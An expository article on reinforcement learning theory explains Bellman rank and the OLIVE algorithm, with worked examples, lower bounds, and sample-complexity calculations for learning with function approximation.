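# Bellman Rank, Witness Rank and Bilinear Classes: Structural Conditions for Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation

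## Reinforcement learning with large state spaces, and why it needs structure

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a learner tries to find a good way of acting by trial and error. It acts in an environment whose rules it does not know, observes what happens, and collects a numerical reward. Over many attempts, it should learn to earn nearly the highest possible reward. Theorists study how many attempts this takes.

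Theorists have almost solved reinforcement learning for environments with few distinct situations, or states. Most environments of interest have far too many states for that theory to be useful. The board game Go, for example, has up to $2\times 10^{170}$, according to *$\sqrt{n}$-Regret for Learning in Markov Decision Processes with Function Approximation* (Dong, Peng and colleagues, 2019). A learner in such an environment will never see most states, so it has to generalise from those it has seen. It does this by searching a class of candidate functions, such as all the functions that one neural network can represent. In the worst case, the number of attempts this search takes grows exponentially with the length of the task. Since 2016, theorists have looked for conditions on the environment and the function class that rule out this worst case, and Bellman rank, witness rank and bilinear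 classes are among those they have found.

### Markov decision processes and the Bellman equation

The standard model is the episodic Markov decision process (MDP), in which each episode lasts $H$ steps. At step $h$ the learner observes a state $s_h$, chooses an action $a_h$ from $A$ possible actions, and receives a reward $r_h$. The environment then draws the next state $s_{h+1}$ from a probability distribution that depends only on $h$, $s_h$ and $a_h$. To keep the formulas short, we assume that every episode starts in the same state $s_1$ and that the total reward of an episode lies between 0 and 1.

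A policy $\pi$ is a rule that assigns an action to each state at each step. Its V-function, $V^\pi_h(s)$, is the expected total reward from step $h$ to the end of the episode when the learner starts in state $s$ and follows $\pi$. Its Q-function, $Q^\pi_h(s,a)$, is the same quantity when the learner takes action $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards. $V^\pi$ denotes the value at the start of the episode, and $V^*$ and $Q^*$ denote the values under the best possible policy. The greedy policy of a Q-function takes the action with the highest Q-value in each state. The greedy policy of $Q^*$ is optimal, which is why many algorithms try to learn $Q^*$.

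The optimal Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation:

$$Q^*_h(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_h + \max_{a'} Q^*_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a') \;\big|\; s_h=s,\ a_h=a\,\big], \qquad Q^*_{H+1}=0.$$

The right-hand side is defined for any function $g$ in place of $Q^*_{h+1}$. The Bellman operator $\mathcal{B}_h$ maps $g$ to the resulting function of $(s,a)$, so the equation can be written as $Q^*_h=\mathcal{B}_h Q^*_{h+1}$.

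A simple example has two steps and two actions, left and right. In the starting state $s$, left gives reward 0.2 and leads to state $u$, while right gives reward 0 and leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability. At the second step, in $u$, left gives 0 and right gives 0.2; in $v$, left gives 0.8 and right gives 0. We work backwards from the second step, where the highest reward is 0.2 in $u$ and 0.8 in $v$. So $Q^*_1(s,\text{left}) = 0.2+0.2 = 0.4$ and $Q^*_1(s,\text{right}) = 0 + \tfrac12(0.2)+\tfrac12(0.8) = 0.5$. The optimal policy goes right in $s$, although left gives a larger immediate reward.

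### Hypotheses, realizability and completeness

A learner can store $Q^*$ in a table when there are three states, but with $10^{170}$ states it needs function approximation, where it starts from a class $F$ of hypotheses and tries to find a good one. A hypothesis $f=(f_1,\dots,f_H)$ assigns a number to every state and action at every step, as a Q-function does, with $f_{H+1}=0$. Its greedy policy is $\pi_f$, and its predicted value is $V_f=\max_a f_1(s_1,a)$. A hypothesis can also be a complete model of the environment, from which the learner computes a Q-function. The natural measure of a finite class's size is $\log|F|$, and covering numbers and similar quantities replace it for infinite classes.

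Realizability is the assumption that $Q^*$ belongs to $F$. Bellman completeness is the assumption that for every $f$ in $F$ and every step $h$, the function $\mathcal{B}_h f_{h+1}$ also belongs to the class (or to a second, helper class that the learner has available). When the class serves as its own helper, completeness implies realizability: applying $\mathcal{B}_H$ to zero gives $Q^*_H$, applying $\mathcal{B}_{H-1}$ to that gives $Q^*_{H-1}$, and so on back to the first step. The converse fails, and the example above is enough to see it. Let $f$ be a hypothesis that goes wrong in two places:

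| State and action | $Q^*$ | $f$ |
|---|---|---|
| $s$, left | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| $s$, right | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $u$, left | 0 | 0.6 |
| $u$, right | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| $v$, left | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| $v$, right | 0 | 0 |

The class that contains only $Q^*$ is both realizable and complete. Adding $f$ preserves realizability but breaks completeness, because the Bellman operator turns the second-step values of $f$ into $0.2+0.6=0.8$ for left and $\tfrac12(0.6)+\tfrac12(0.8)=0.7$ for right, and no function in the class has those first-step values. Dong and colleagues make the general point that enlarging a class can never destroy realizability but can destroy completeness. A larger class is therefore not necessarily a safer choice.

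Realizability is therefore the weaker assumption. It is enough in most of statistics and machine learning, but Jiang and Xie (2025) warn in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that it is often not enough in reinforcement learning.

### The average Bellman error

A learner cannot compare a hypothesis with $Q^*$, which it does not know. It can check whether the hypothesis agrees with itself from one step to the next. The measure most of the later theory uses comes from Jiang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2016), in *Contextual Decision Processes with Low Bellman Rank are PAC-Learnable*. The average Bellman error of $f$ at step $h$ under a roll-in policy $\pi$ is

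$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\,\big],$$

where $\pi$ chooses the actions at steps $1$ to $h-1$ and $\pi_f$ chooses $a_h$ and $a_{h+1}$. The roll-in policy fixes which states the test covers. For $Q^*$ the error is zero under every roll-in policy, because the Bellman equation holds in every state. For other hypotheses it can be zero by luck, since overestimates in some states may cancel underestimates in others.

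Now let the hypothesis's own greedy policy do the rolling in, and add the errors up over the episode. All $H$ expectations then run over the same distribution of trajectories, that of $\pi_f$, so the sum is a single expectation:

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_f}\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(f_h(s_h,a_h)-f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a_{h+1})\big)-\sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h\Big].$$

In the first inner sum every term except $f_1$ and $f_{H+1}$ appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and $f_{H+1}$ is zero. What remains is $f_1(s_1,a_1)$, whose expectation is the predicted value, minus the total reward, whose expectation is the policy's true value:

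$$V_f - V^{\pi_f}=\sum_{h=1}^{H}\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_f).$$

In the example, $f$ predicts a value of 0.9, but its greedy policy goes left twice and earns 0.2. The first-step error is $0.9-0.2-0.6=0.1$ and the second-step error is $0.6-0-0=0.6$. They add up to 0.7, which is exactly the difference between the predicted and earned values. Jiang and colleagues point out that older results of this kind were usually loose inequalities because they compared the policy's value with the optimal value, while comparing it with the hypothesis's prediction gives an equality.

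The identity is useful when combined with optimism, which means acting on the hypothesis with the highest predicted value among those not yet ruled out. If $Q^*$ is still among them, the chosen $f$ has $V_f\ge V^*$, so $V^*-V^{\pi_f}$ is at most the sum of the Bellman errors. Either the errors are small and the policy is nearly optimal, or some step has a sizeable error, which is evidence against $f$. Without optimism, a policy can be poor even when its average Bellman errors are all zero. Jiang and colleagues give an example in which one action always gives reward 0 and another always gives reward 1. A hypothesis that predicts 0 for both and breaks ties in favour of the first has zero average Bellman errors, but its policy receives no reward.

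### PAC guarantees and regret

Theorists score a learner in two ways. A PAC guarantee (for "probably approximately correct") bounds the number of episodes after which the learner outputs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, a policy whose value is within $\epsilon$ of $V^*$; Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, surveys results of this form. How badly the learner performs before that point does not matter. Regret charges for every episode. If the learner follows policy $\pi_t$ in episode $t$, then

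$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(V^*-V^{\pi_t}\big).$$

A regret bound converts easily into a PAC guarantee. A learner with low regret has mostly played good policies, so one of its $T$ policies, picked at random, is good on average. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), following *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (Jin, Bubeck and colleagues, 2018), gives the general rule that if regret is at most $B\,T^{1-\alpha}$, the randomly picked policy is $\epsilon$-optimal on average after about $(B/\epsilon)^{1/\alpha}$ episodes. For regret of $B\sqrt T$, this is about $B^2/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

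Going the other way costs something. Suppose a PAC learner needs $C/\epsilon^2$ episodes. The obvious recipe is explore-then-commit: run the learner, then play its output policy for the rest of the $T$ episodes. Each exploratory episode loses at most 1 and each later one at most $\epsilon$, so

$$\text{Regret}(T)\;\le\;\frac{C}{\epsilon^2}+\epsilon\,T.$$

Reducing $\epsilon$ lengthens exploration but lowers the regret after the learner commits to a policy. The two terms balance at $\epsilon=(C/T)^{1/3}$, where each equals $C^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $C=1{,}000$ and a million episodes, $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the learner explores for 100,000 episodes, and its total regret may reach 200,000. A regret bound of $\sqrt{CT}$, which would give the same PAC guarantee, is about 32,000.

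A cleverer wrapper around the same PAC learner does not help. *Unifying PAC and Regret* (Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill, 2017) gives an MDP and an algorithm that meets a PAC bound of order $1/\epsilon^2$ but still has regret of order at least $T^{2/3}$. The paper's PAC definition counts the episodes in which the learner is more than $\epsilon$ below the optimum, and explore-then-commit satisfies this version too. A PAC bound allows heavy losses during exploration and a loss just under $\epsilon$ in every episode afterward. To reach $\sqrt T$ regret, a learner must keep improving while limiting its losses from exploration. The paper shows that regret of order $\sqrt T$ follows from a stronger guarantee, which limits the number of episodes with loss above $\epsilon$ to order $1/\epsilon^2$ for all values of $\epsilon$ at once in a single run.

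### What a table costs

In the tabular case, where the MDP has $S$ states, the best possible regret is of order $\sqrt{H^3SAT}$, up to logarithmic factors, when the reward at each step is between 0 and 1. Jin and colleagues give the lower bound, and *Bellman Eluder Dimension* (Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, 2021) lists algorithms that attain it. Steier's survey gives the corresponding PAC sample complexity as $SAH^3/\epsilon^2$ episodes.

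On this scale, no learner can lose more than $HT$ in $T$ episodes. The tabular bound is smaller than this only when $T$ exceeds $HSA$, so for a game with $10^{170}$ states it guarantees nothing useful for any feasible number of episodes. A better tabular algorithm would not solve this problem, because there is a lower bound of the same order. Tabular algorithms treat all states as unrelated, which is accurate in the worst case.

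Where the tabular theory applies, though, it shows how much good exploration can help. The combination lock is an old test case. For the first $H/2$ steps, a single action keeps the learner in a special state and any other action removes it for good. Only a learner that stayed to the end receives a reward. Q-learning, a classic method, updates a table of Q-values after each step. The 2018 Q-learning paper explains that if the table starts at zero and the learner explores by taking occasional random actions, it sees no reward until it finds the whole sequence by chance, which has probability at most $A^{-H/2}$ per episode. With a bonus for rarely tried actions, the same method has regret polynomial in $S$, $A$ and $H$. There are only $SAH$ combinations of state, action and step to try, and the bonus leads the learner through them.

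### The tree with one good path

Function approximation is meant to replace the dependence on $S$ with a dependence on $\log|F|$, but realizability alone is not enough to achieve this. *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations* (Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford, 2016) proves this, and Jiang and colleagues restate the proof for a tree-shaped MDP.

The states form a tree of depth $H$. Transitions are deterministic, and each of the $A$ actions at a node leads to a different child, so there are $A^H$ complete paths. Reward comes only at the end of a path, and it is 1 with probability $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ on a single winning path and with probability $\tfrac12$ on every other path. The class $F$ contains one hypothesis $f_p$ for each path $p$, which assigns $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ to every action along $p$ and $\tfrac12$ to all other actions. Whichever path is the winning one, its hypothesis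 is exactly $Q^*$, so realizability holds.

The learner knows all this except which path is best. The states it passes through only record the actions it has taken, so the only useful information in an episode comes from the coin flip at the end. The problem is therefore the same as finding the best of $A^H$ slot machines when one of them pays slightly more often than the rest. A standard argument shows that with fewer than about $A^H/(72\epsilon^2)$ trials, every algorithm fails with probability at least one third on some instance.

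With 4 actions, 20 steps and $\epsilon=0.1$, this is about $1.5\times10^{12}$ episodes. Yet $\log|F|$ is only $H\log A$, or about 28, which is small for ordinary classification. Jiang and Xie attribute the difference to the fact that, in classification, a plain average over the same data estimates the error rate of any fixed classifier, because the examples come from one distribution that does not depend on the classifier. By Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound, about 1,500 labelled examples suffice to estimate the error of all $4^{20}$ classifiers at once to within 0.1, with probability two thirds.

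In reinforcement learning, the distribution of states at step $h$ depends on the policy the learner followed to get there. Data from one policy test a hypothesis only on the states that policy reaches, and a hypothesis that fits those states can be badly wrong elsewhere. The learner can try to imitate the supervised approach by acting uniformly at random and reweighting each trajectory by how much more likely it would have been under the policy being evaluated. The weight is a product of $H$ ratios, each as large as $A$, and the number of episodes needed grows like $A^H\log|F|/\epsilon^2$. This method always works given enough episodes, but the tree shows that its exponential factor is unavoidable without further assumptions. For $H=1$ the factor is just $A$, so one-step problems (contextual bandits) avoid the exponential growth.

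The same lower bound holds in the original version of the construction, where the environment has only two hidden states per step, "still on the winning path" and "off it". The learner cannot see which one it is in, and the hypotheses depend on the whole history of actions. This suggests that the number of nodes in the tree is not the source of the difficulty. Krishnamurthy and colleagues show that learning can be efficient under further restrictions. If transitions are deterministic, at most $S$ hidden states exist per step, and $Q^*$ depends only on the current observation, their algorithm needs on the order of $SA^2H^6\log|F|/\epsilon^3$ episodes, however many distinct observations there are. Restricting the form of the functions is not enough in general, since exponential lower bounds exist even for linear functions.

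The average Bellman error makes the difficulty more precise. In the tree, a wrong hypothesis $f_p$ has zero error at every step before the last. At the last step, its error is $\epsilon$ if the roll-in policy has taken the first $H-1$ actions of $p$, and zero otherwise (ignoring ties). Consider a table of these last-step errors with a row for each hypothesis and a column for each roll-in policy. Nearly every column is nonzero for a different small group of hypotheses, so the errors under one policy don't help predict those under another, and the table has rank of order $A^{H-1}$.

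In the two-step example, the second-step error of $f$ is 0.6 times the probability of reaching $u$, so it is 0.6 if the roll-in policy goes left and 0.3 if it goes right. One number determines the error under every roll-in policy. In any MDP with $S$ states, $S$ numbers per hypothesis are enough, because the average Bellman error is a weighted sum of errors in single states. When there are too many states to enumerate, a structural condition has to make a similarly small set of numbers sufficient. It must guarantee that a hypothesis that has passed its tests under a modest number of roll-in policies cannot keep failing under new ones, and the most direct way to guarantee this is to bound the rank of the table.

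## Bellman rank and the OLIVE algorithm

For each step $h$, the Bellman error matrix has a row for each roll-in policy and a column for each hypothesis. The entry in row $g$ and column $f$ is $\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_g)$, where $f$ is the hypothesis under test and $g$ is used only for its greedy policy $\pi_g$, which the learner follows to reach step $h$. There are $H$ of these matrices, each of size $|F| \times |F|$. The table of errors for the tree had its rows and columns the other way around, but transposing it leaves the rank unchanged and makes the algebra easier to read.

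Jiang and colleagues define the Bellman rank by a factorisation. An environment and a class $F$ have Bellman rank $d$ if $d$ is the smallest number for which, at every step $h$, there are maps $X_h$ and $W_h$ from $F$ to $\mathbb{R}^d$ with

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_g)=\langle X_h(g),\,W_h(f)\rangle\quad\text{for all } f,g\in F,$$

and $\|X_h(g)\|\cdot\|W_h(f)\|\le\zeta$ for some finite $\zeta$. The vector $X_h(g)$ describes where $\pi_g$ takes the learner, and $W_h(f)$ describes what is wrong with $f$. The learner does not need to know either of them. It only matters that they exist. Steier describes the condition as confining the Bellman errors to a low-dimensional space, however large the function class.

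Without the norm condition, the Bellman rank is the largest ordinary rank among the $H$ matrices. A finite class always has some finite $\zeta$, so only the size of $\zeta$ matters. It is $2\sqrt d$ in several of the main examples, and the guarantees depend on it only logarithmically.

The Bellman rank depends on both the environment and the hypothesis class. Removing hypotheses deletes rows and columns of the Bellman error matrix, so it cannot raise the rank, but adding hypotheses can. In most of the examples below, though, the environment alone keeps the rank low for every class of a given form.

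### Q-type and V-type

The definition above is the V-type version, in which the tested hypothesis chooses the action at step $h$. The Q-type version changes only that one action:

| | V-type | Q-type |
|---|---|---|
| Actions at steps $1$ to $h-1$ | $\pi_g$ | $\pi_g$ |
| Action at step $h$ | $\pi_f$ | $\pi_g$ |
| Quantity averaged | $f_h(s_h,a_h)-r_h-\max_{a'}f_{h+1}(s_{h+1},a')$ | the same |
| How the learner collects test data | follows $\pi_g$, then acts at random at step $h$ | follows $\pi_g$ throughout |

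Jiang and colleagues used the V-type Bellman rank. In *Bilinear Classes*, Du, Kakade and colleagues (2021) define the Q-type as a natural extension of it. They interpret the V-type as requiring consistent state values and the Q-type as requiring consistent state-action values.

When $f=g$, the roll-in policy comes from the hypothesis being evaluated and the two errors are equal, so the previous section's identity for $V_f-V^{\pi_f}$ holds for both. However, each rank is small in some natural problems where the other is large.

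The number of actions $A$ matters for the V-type because one batch of data has to test many hypotheses that prescribe different actions at step $h$. Choosing that action at random produces data for testing all of them, but only about one episode in $A$ contains the action that a particular hypothesis prescribes. In the Q-type, the action does not depend on the hypothesis under test, so every episode can be used to test every hypothesis.

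### An example with two hidden states

Suppose a robot starts each episode in a lobby and goes through one of three doors. Door 1 always leads to room $u$. Door 2 leads to $u$ or $v$ with equal probability, and door 3 leads to $u$ with probability 0.2 and to $v$ with probability 0.8. Inside the room, the robot sees only a camera image, and it never sees the same image twice. It then takes one more action and receives a reward. With the best action, this reward averages 0.3 in $u$ and 0.5 in $v$. There is no reward in the lobby. No image can come from both rooms, so $Q^*$ is a function of the image, but the robot does not know which images belong to which room.

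Take three candidate functions, each with a different favourite door. Their predictions differ from image to image, but the average Bellman error at step 2 depends only on their averages within each room:

| Candidate | Door | Predicted and earned in $u$ | Predicted and earned in $v$ | Error in $u$ | Error in $v$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f^1$ | 1 | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| $f^2$ | 2 | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.9 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |
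| $f^3$ | 3 | 0.5 and 0.3 | 0.3 and 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

To find an entry of the matrix, weight the two errors of the tested candidate by the probabilities that the roll-in policy's door leads to $u$ and to $v$. All nine entries together are a matrix product:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\\0.2&0.8\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0&0.2\\0&0.4&-0.2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0.4&0&0.2\\0.2&0.2&0\\0.08&0.32&-0.12\end{pmatrix}.$$

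The rows of the left matrix are the vectors $X_2$, one for each door, and the columns of the middle matrix are the vectors $W_2$, one for each candidate. Because these vectors are two-dimensional, the product has rank at most 2. Here the rank is exactly 2, and the last column is half the first column minus half the second. The last column contains a zero because door 2 leads equally often to the room where $f^3$ predicts 0.2 too much and to the room where it predicts 0.2 too little, so the errors cancel.

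With a million candidates, the matrix would have a million rows and a million columns, but its rank would still be at most 2. This bound does not depend on the number of possible images.

### Contextual decision processes

Jiang and colleagues prove their results for what they call contextual decision processes, which are more general than MDPs. At each step the learner sees a context, takes an action and receives a reward. The reward and the next context may depend on the entire episode so far. A policy maps the current context to an action.

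The modeller chooses what to use as the context. In an MDP, it is the state and the step number. In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the learner sees only an observation that depends on a hidden state. The context can then be the whole history, which is enough to represent an optimal policy. It can also be the latest observation, or a short window such as the last four frames of an Atari game. This wider model does not make learning easier, since the tree with one good path is a special case of it, but it allows one definition of Bellman rank to cover environments that theorists had treated separately.

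### Environments with low Bellman rank

Most of the examples share one argument. Suppose that at step $h$ there is a variable $z$ with $d$ possible values, and that once $z$ is fixed, the rest of the test no longer depends on how the learner got there. Then

$$\mathcal{E}_h(f,\pi_g)=\sum_{z}\Pr(z\mid\pi_g)\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{Bellman error of } f\mid z\big],$$

which is an inner product of $d$ probabilities with $d$ conditional errors. The probabilities sum to 1, so their vector has length at most 1. Each conditional error is at most 2 in absolute value, so the other vector has length at most $2\sqrt d$, and this gives $\zeta=2\sqrt d$.

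| Environment | What carries the influence of the roll-in policy | Bound on the rank |
|---|---|---|
| Tabular MDP | the state | number of states |
| Low-rank MDP | a latent variable behind each transition | rank of the transition matrix |
| Reactive POMDP | the hidden state | number of hidden states |
| Reactive PSR | predictions about future observations, and the last action | PSR rank times $A$ |
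| LQR with $n$ state variables | second moments of the state | $n^2+1$ |

In a low-rank MDP, the matrix of transition probabilities has a row for each state-action pair and a column for each next state, and it factors through $d$ dimensions. Jiang and colleagues prove the bound when the rows of both factors are probability distributions. In that case, the state and action determine the distribution of a latent variable $z$ with $d$ values, and $z$ determines the distribution of the next state. The roll-in policy can influence $s_h$ only through $z$. The same algebra works for other kinds of factors, but $X_h(g)$ is then an average of feature vectors instead of a list of probabilities, and $\zeta$ depends on how large the factors are. No sample-efficient algorithm for low-rank MDPs existed before this result.

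In a reactive POMDP, the candidate functions depend only on the current observation. Examples include the robot's two rooms and the grid worlds that experimenters use to test agents on raw pixel images. If the functions can depend on the history, a POMDP with only two hidden states per step can be exponentially hard. This happens in the hidden-state version of the tree, where the errors of history-dependent hypotheses vary with the roll-in policy even after the hidden state is fixed.

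The opposite case, with many hidden states and few observations, also has low rank if the functions are reactive. With $k$ possible observations and $m$ possible rewards, the rank is at most $k^2mA$, the number of combinations of observation, action, reward and next observation. This case includes MDPs in which a known rule groups the states and $Q^*$ depends only on the group.

A predictive state representation (PSR) describes a partially observable system using the probabilities of certain future observations given certain actions, instead of hidden states. Its rank $L$ is the number of predictions needed, which is never more than the number of hidden states in an equivalent POMDP. The paper's overview table gives a bound of $L$ on the Bellman rank, but the formal proof gives $LA$. The predictions summarise the history before the roll-in policy's last action, but that action also affects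 what the learner sees at step $h$, so the proof uses a separate block of $L$ numbers for each possible last action.

The linear quadratic regulator (LQR) is a standard problem in control theory. The state is a vector $x$ of $n$ real numbers, the next state is a linear function of $x$ and the action, plus noise, and the cost at each step is quadratic. If the policies are linear and the value functions quadratic, the Bellman error of a hypothesis at $x$ is also quadratic, of the form $x^\top\!Mx+c$. Its average under a roll-in policy depends only on the $n^2$ averages of products $x_ix_j$ and a constant, so the Bellman rank is at most $n^2+1$. The norm parameter $\zeta$ is exponential in $H$, but OLIVE's sample complexity bound depends only on its logarithm, which adds a factor of about $H$.

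The guarantee for Jiang and colleagues' algorithm nevertheless does not cover LQR, because LQR's actions are real vectors. The algorithm tries random actions at the tested step, and its sample bound is proportional to the number of actions $A$, which is infinite for LQR. Jin and colleagues point out that LQR also has a small Q-type rank. They consider the Q-type more suitable for control problems because its sample bounds do not contain $A$.

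### How OLIVE works

The algorithm is OLIVE, for "Optimism Led Iterative Value-function Elimination". The learner keeps a set of surviving hypotheses, which at the start is all of $F$, and repeats the following round:

1. Among the survivors, take the hypothesis $f_t$ with the highest predicted value, and let $\pi_t$ be its greedy policy.
2. Follow $\pi_t$ for a batch of episodes, and estimate the average Bellman error $\mathcal{E}_h(f_t,\pi_t)$ at every step $h$. The batch size is of order $H^2/\epsilon^2$, up to logarithms.
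3. If the $H$ estimates add up to at most $5\epsilon/8$, stop and output $\pi_t$.
4. Otherwise at least one step has an estimated error of $5\epsilon/(8H)$ or more. Pick such a step and call it $h_t$.
5. Collect a larger batch by following $\pi_t$ again, except that the action at step $h_t$ is uniformly random. Estimate $\mathcal{E}_{h_t}(f,\pi_t)$ for every survivor $f$, and discard those whose estimate exceeds $\phi=\epsilon/(12H\sqrt d)$ in absolute value.

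When the starting state is random, the learner also collects a preliminary batch of data to estimate the hypotheses' predicted values. This batch is unnecessary if the starting state is fixed, because the learner can compute those values directly from the hypotheses.

The last step of the round tests every surviving $f$ on the same data. An episode counts towards the estimate for $f$ only if the random action matches the one $\pi_f$ would have taken, and it then gets weight $A$ to make up for the episodes that did not match. The average over the batch is an unbiased estimate of the V-type error. This avoids the exponential weights of the previous section's reweighting method because the learner randomises one action instead of all $H$. Jin and colleagues' Q-type version of OLIVE omits the random action and the weights.

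The robot shows how this works if the estimates are exact and the thresholds are zero. Add $Q^*$ to the class, and suppose each candidate's prediction in the lobby for its own door agrees with what it predicts inside the rooms:

| Hypothesis | Door | Predicted value | Value earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f^1$ | 1 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| $f^2$ | 2 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| $Q^*$ | 3 | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| $f^3$ | 3 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

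The learner starts with $f^1$, the most optimistic hypothesis, and finds an error of 0.4 at step 2. Door 1 always leads to $u$, so this round eliminates every hypothesis with a nonzero error in $u$, namely $f^1$ and $f^3$. The learner then tries $f^2$, finds an error of 0.2 under that hypothesis's own policy, and eliminates it. Only $Q^*$ is left. It passes the test, and the learner outputs its policy. The learner discarded $f^3$ because its predictions were wrong, even though its policy was optimal, but this does no harm because $Q^*$ has the same policy.

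Adding a million candidates would hardly lengthen the run. After a round with door 1, all surviving candidates have zero error in $u$. After a further round, with door 2, they also have zero error in $v$, so none of them can fail at step 2 again.

Noisy estimates change the optimism argument of the previous section only slightly. If $Q^*$ is in the class and every estimate in the elimination step is within $\phi$ of its true value, then $Q^*$ survives and the loss of the chosen policy is still at most the sum of its Bellman errors. When the learner stops, the estimated sum is at most $5\epsilon/8$ and the estimation errors add at most $\epsilon/8$. The remaining $\epsilon/4$ covers errors in the predicted values when the starting state is random.

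Optimism also keeps the learner from getting stuck on poor hypotheses that it cannot eliminate. No test can eliminate a poor hypothesis whose average Bellman errors are all zero, and there could be exponentially many of these. An optimistic learner never selects one that predicts a value below $V^*$ as long as $Q^*$ has not been eliminated.

OLIVE has a PAC guarantee but no sublinear regret guarantee. It is more a statistical result than a practical method, because each round searches through all the surviving candidate functions. *Breaking the Computational Barrier* (2026) describes algorithms for low Bellman rank and related conditions as typically computationally intractable.

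### Why the number of rounds is about $dH$

With exact estimates, the bound follows from linear algebra. Suppose a round with $f_t$ eliminates hypotheses at step $h$. Every surviving $f$ then satisfies $\langle X_h(f_t),W_h(f)\rangle=0$. If a later round with $f_{t'}$ eliminates at the same step, then $\langle X_h(f_{t'}),W_h(f_{t'})\rangle\neq0$, because $f_{t'}$ has nonzero average Bellman error there under its own policy. But $f_{t'}$ survived the earlier rounds, so $W_h(f_{t'})$ is orthogonal to all the earlier $X$ vectors, and $X_h(f_{t'})$ cannot be a linear combination of them. Each eliminating round at step $h$ therefore adds a linearly independent vector in $\mathbb{R}^d$, so there are at most $d$ such rounds per step and $dH$ over all $H$ steps.

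This argument fails when the estimates are noisy. The survivors' errors are then small rather than zero, and a new vector can be linearly independent of the old ones while pointing in almost the same direction. Jiang and colleagues instead measure progress by volume, using geometry from the analysis of the ellipsoid method in linear programming.

All the vectors $W_h(f)$ start inside a ball. A round at step $h$ with roll-in vector $X$ leaves only those with $|\langle X,W\rangle|\le2\phi$, where one $\phi$ is the elimination threshold and the other allows for estimation error. This cuts the region containing the vectors down to the part between two parallel planes, and the proof tracks the smallest ellipsoid that contains that part.

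The hypothesis that triggered the round had not yet been eliminated, so its $W$ was inside the region. Its error under its own policy was at least $\epsilon/(2H)$, which equals $6\sqrt d\,\phi$ by the choice of threshold. The region therefore extended at least $3\sqrt d$ times as far in the direction of $X$ as the new slab does.

The factor $\sqrt d$ is necessary because an ellipsoid that encloses a slice through the middle of a ball can be narrower than the ball in the direction of the cut only if it bulges in the other $d-1$ directions. If the slice is thicker than about $1/\sqrt d$ of the ball's width, the smallest enclosing ellipsoid is no smaller than the ball. If the thickness is $1/(3\sqrt d)$ of the ball's width, the ellipsoid shrinks to a third of its width in the direction of the cut, while stretching in the other directions multiplies the volume by at most $e^{4/9}\approx1.56$.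 The new volume is at most 0.52 of the old, and Jiang and colleagues use the rounder figure 0.6.

The volume cannot shrink forever. A vector $W$ short enough to satisfy $|\langle X,W\rangle|\le2\phi$ for every possible $X$ is never cut away, so the region always contains a small ball. The ratio of the two balls' radii is at most $\zeta/(2\phi)$, which limits the number of rounds at each step to

$$d\,\frac{\log(\zeta/2\phi)}{\log(5/3)}.$$

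The total is at most $H$ times this, or $dH$ up to a logarithmic factor. For $d=5$, $H=10$, $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\zeta=2\sqrt5$, the logarithmic factor is about 17, so the cap is about 850 rounds rather than $dH=50$.

The argument relies on the learner being able to roll in with the policy of the hypothesis it suspects. An offline learner cannot do this because it has only a fixed set of past data. *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* (2026) shows that low Q-type Bellman rank is not enough offline, even when the data satisfy the usual coverage assumptions. It recovers efficient learning by also assuming that the data come in pairs of transitions, each pair from a single randomly drawn policy, and that the policies behind the data cover the space of $X$ vectors. If either assumption fails, polynomially many samples are no longer enough.

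### The sample bound

Jiang and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, OLIVE outputs an $\epsilon$-optimal policy when $Q^*$ is in the class, after a number of episodes of order

$$\frac{d^2H^3A\,\log(|F|/\delta)}{\epsilon^2},$$

leaving out $\log\zeta$ and other logarithmic factors. There are about $dH$ rounds, and elimination dominates the cost of each. To estimate errors to within $\phi$ takes about $1/\phi^2$ useful episodes, which is of order $H^2d/\epsilon^2$. The random action multiplies this by $A$, and testing all hypotheses at once contributes $\log|F|$. In Jin and colleagues' result for the Q-type version, the factor $A$ disappears.

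For $d=5$, $H=10$, $A=4$, $|F|=10^6$, $\delta=0.05$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the formula gives

$$\frac{25\times1{,}000\times4\times16.8}{0.01}\approx1.7\times10^8.$$

With the explicit constants that Jiang and colleagues also give, OLIVE would use about $2.3\times10^{10}$ episodes in each elimination batch and up to $2\times10^{13}$ in total on the same problem. The learner may stop after far fewer than 850 rounds, but each eliminating round still uses a full batch. The figure above is neither an estimate of how many episodes OLIVE would need nor a lower limit on what a better algorithm would need.

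The formula is more useful for showing how the number of episodes grows. Doubling $H$ to 20 multiplies the number OLIVE needs by 8. Reweighting whole trajectories takes $A^H\log(|F|/\delta)/\epsilon^2$ episodes. For $H=10$ this is about $1.8\times10^9$, only ten times as many as OLIVE, but doubling $H$ multiplies it by about a million. Increasing the class from $10^6$ to $10^{12}$ hypotheses less than doubles the number of episodes OLIVE needs, and the number of possible observations has no effect on it.

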